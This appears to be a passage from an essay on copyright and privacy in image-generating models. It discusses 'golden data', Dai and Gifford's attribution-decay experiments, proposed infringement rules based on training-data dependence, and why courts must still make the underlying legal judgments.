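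Golden data are harder to produce than data without duplicates because someone has to judge whether two pictures stem from the same protected work. The set can contain the *Abbey Road* cover or one parody of it, but not both. It can include any number of *Mona Lisa* parodies because that painting is out of copyright. Cohen thinks this judging is feasible but expensive for tens of thousands of items, which may be enough to adapt an existing model, and hopeless for training a large model from scratch. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen has a strong sense of being able to avoid undue influence from works already seen, but admits to having no good argument that people can do this.

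The paper's most practical suggestion is that if a user copies a work by accident, the model's provider would pay if that work appeared too often in the training data. Experts could settle this by examining the data. A high duplicate count would make the provider responsible under this rule, whereas it prevents a picture from counting as eidetically memorized.

### When removing a work changes nothing

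All these definitions assume that removing a work shows whether it mattered. In the MIT study *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) tested what removal does. They built image generators from many small diffusion models, each trained on a different selection of pictures, and averaged the models' predictions. To find out what a generator would have drawn without a particular picture, they switched off every model that had trained on it and generated the image again from the same random noise. They did this for each picture in the training set and recorded the largest change.

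They trained 24 of these generators on between 256 and 162,770 pictures. Depending on the generator, they removed one picture at a time, all the pictures of one person, or all the work of one artist. In each case, the removals changed the generated pictures much less with the largest training sets than with the smallest, an effect they call attribution decay. A generator trained on 1,336 artworks drew a significantly different picture without Robert Campin's paintings. Another, trained on 50,000 artworks, drew almost the same picture without those of Thomas Jones, even though one of his landscapes was the closest match. To check whether their unusual design had caused the effect, they also trained 1,282 ordinary models on small sets of handwritten digits and found it again.

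Dai and Gifford conclude that it is practically impossible to attribute an output of a current generator to a single picture, person or artist. That is a big extrapolation, because some commercial models were trained on about a billion pictures, roughly 6,000 times as many as their largest set. They also measured how much an image changes when everything else stays the same, not whether someone could still get the original image with another prompt or seed. They acknowledge that a large model can still produce near copies and put the rate at around one in a million, which is consistent with counting attempts, a method Carlini objects to.

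Even if the finding holds for commercial models, it helps developers less than it seems to. Dai and Gifford suggest that it "ostensibly" refutes access, but a developer who trained on a picture clearly had access to it. Lee and colleagues pointed out that a second possible source is no defence either.

Duplicates can also make an obvious copy look independent of the training data. If the data contain 100 copies of a portrait and you remove one, the model will probably still return the portrait. A test that removes one picture at a time would therefore show no dependence on any single copy. Dai and Gifford suspect that such duplicates cause attribution decay, and that removing them may make outputs easier to trace. A developer could therefore do better on the test by leaving the duplicates in.

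Dai made a similar point about David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* to Yavuz, a columnist for *The Art Newspaper*. A model that had never trained on Hockney's work might still produce something like the painting from parodies and glimpses of it (Yavuz, 2026, *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*). Yavuz suggests that a company could then argue in court that it hadn't infringed. But this is the same situation as Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's prints, and copying a work through someone else's version can infringe. Dai sees the irony that, by this test, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

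The economists Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose a law under which an output would infringe if the model couldn't have generated it without a particular work. They prove that, in their mathematical model, such dependence eventually vanishes as the training collection grows, unless highly unusual works keep appearing. The developers with the largest collections would then face the fewest limits. An illustrator whose style resembles that of fifty others would probably have no claim, while one with an unusual style could object even to imitations of it, which copyright now allows.

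Dai and Gifford also think that scale protects privacy, because pictures of people often don't depend on any one person in the training data. That may be true on average, but the EDPB looks at the risk to each person, and a patient with a rare condition may be the exception. Differential privacy suits her better because it limits the worst case.

### What a court would still have to decide

Applying these definitions requires making legal judgments first. Cohen's requires deciding which works are substantially similar and which derive from which others, and Cohen leaves both questions to the law. Near access-freeness requires choosing a safe model and an acceptable budget, and Vyas and colleagues say both choices can depend on the application.

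Fair use is even harder to put into a formula, because it depends on how people use the picture after the model produces it. A definition based only on the model and its training data would treat a magazine's use of a picture the same as a scholar's. To include the use in the formula, someone would have to score its purpose and its effect on the photographer's market, which is the judgment a court makes now. Privacy has the same problem, because the harm can depend on who receives the picture.

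Elkin-Koren and colleagues think mathematics is better used to make vague standards easier to apply. For example, a program could compare a work's elements with a large body of earlier works, because elements that are common there are less likely to be original. In the Skyy case, that could have shown the judges how many earlier advertisements had a bottle standing upright against a plain background. But an unusual element of a photograph, such as Anne Graham Lotz's face, isn't always the photographer's own creation.
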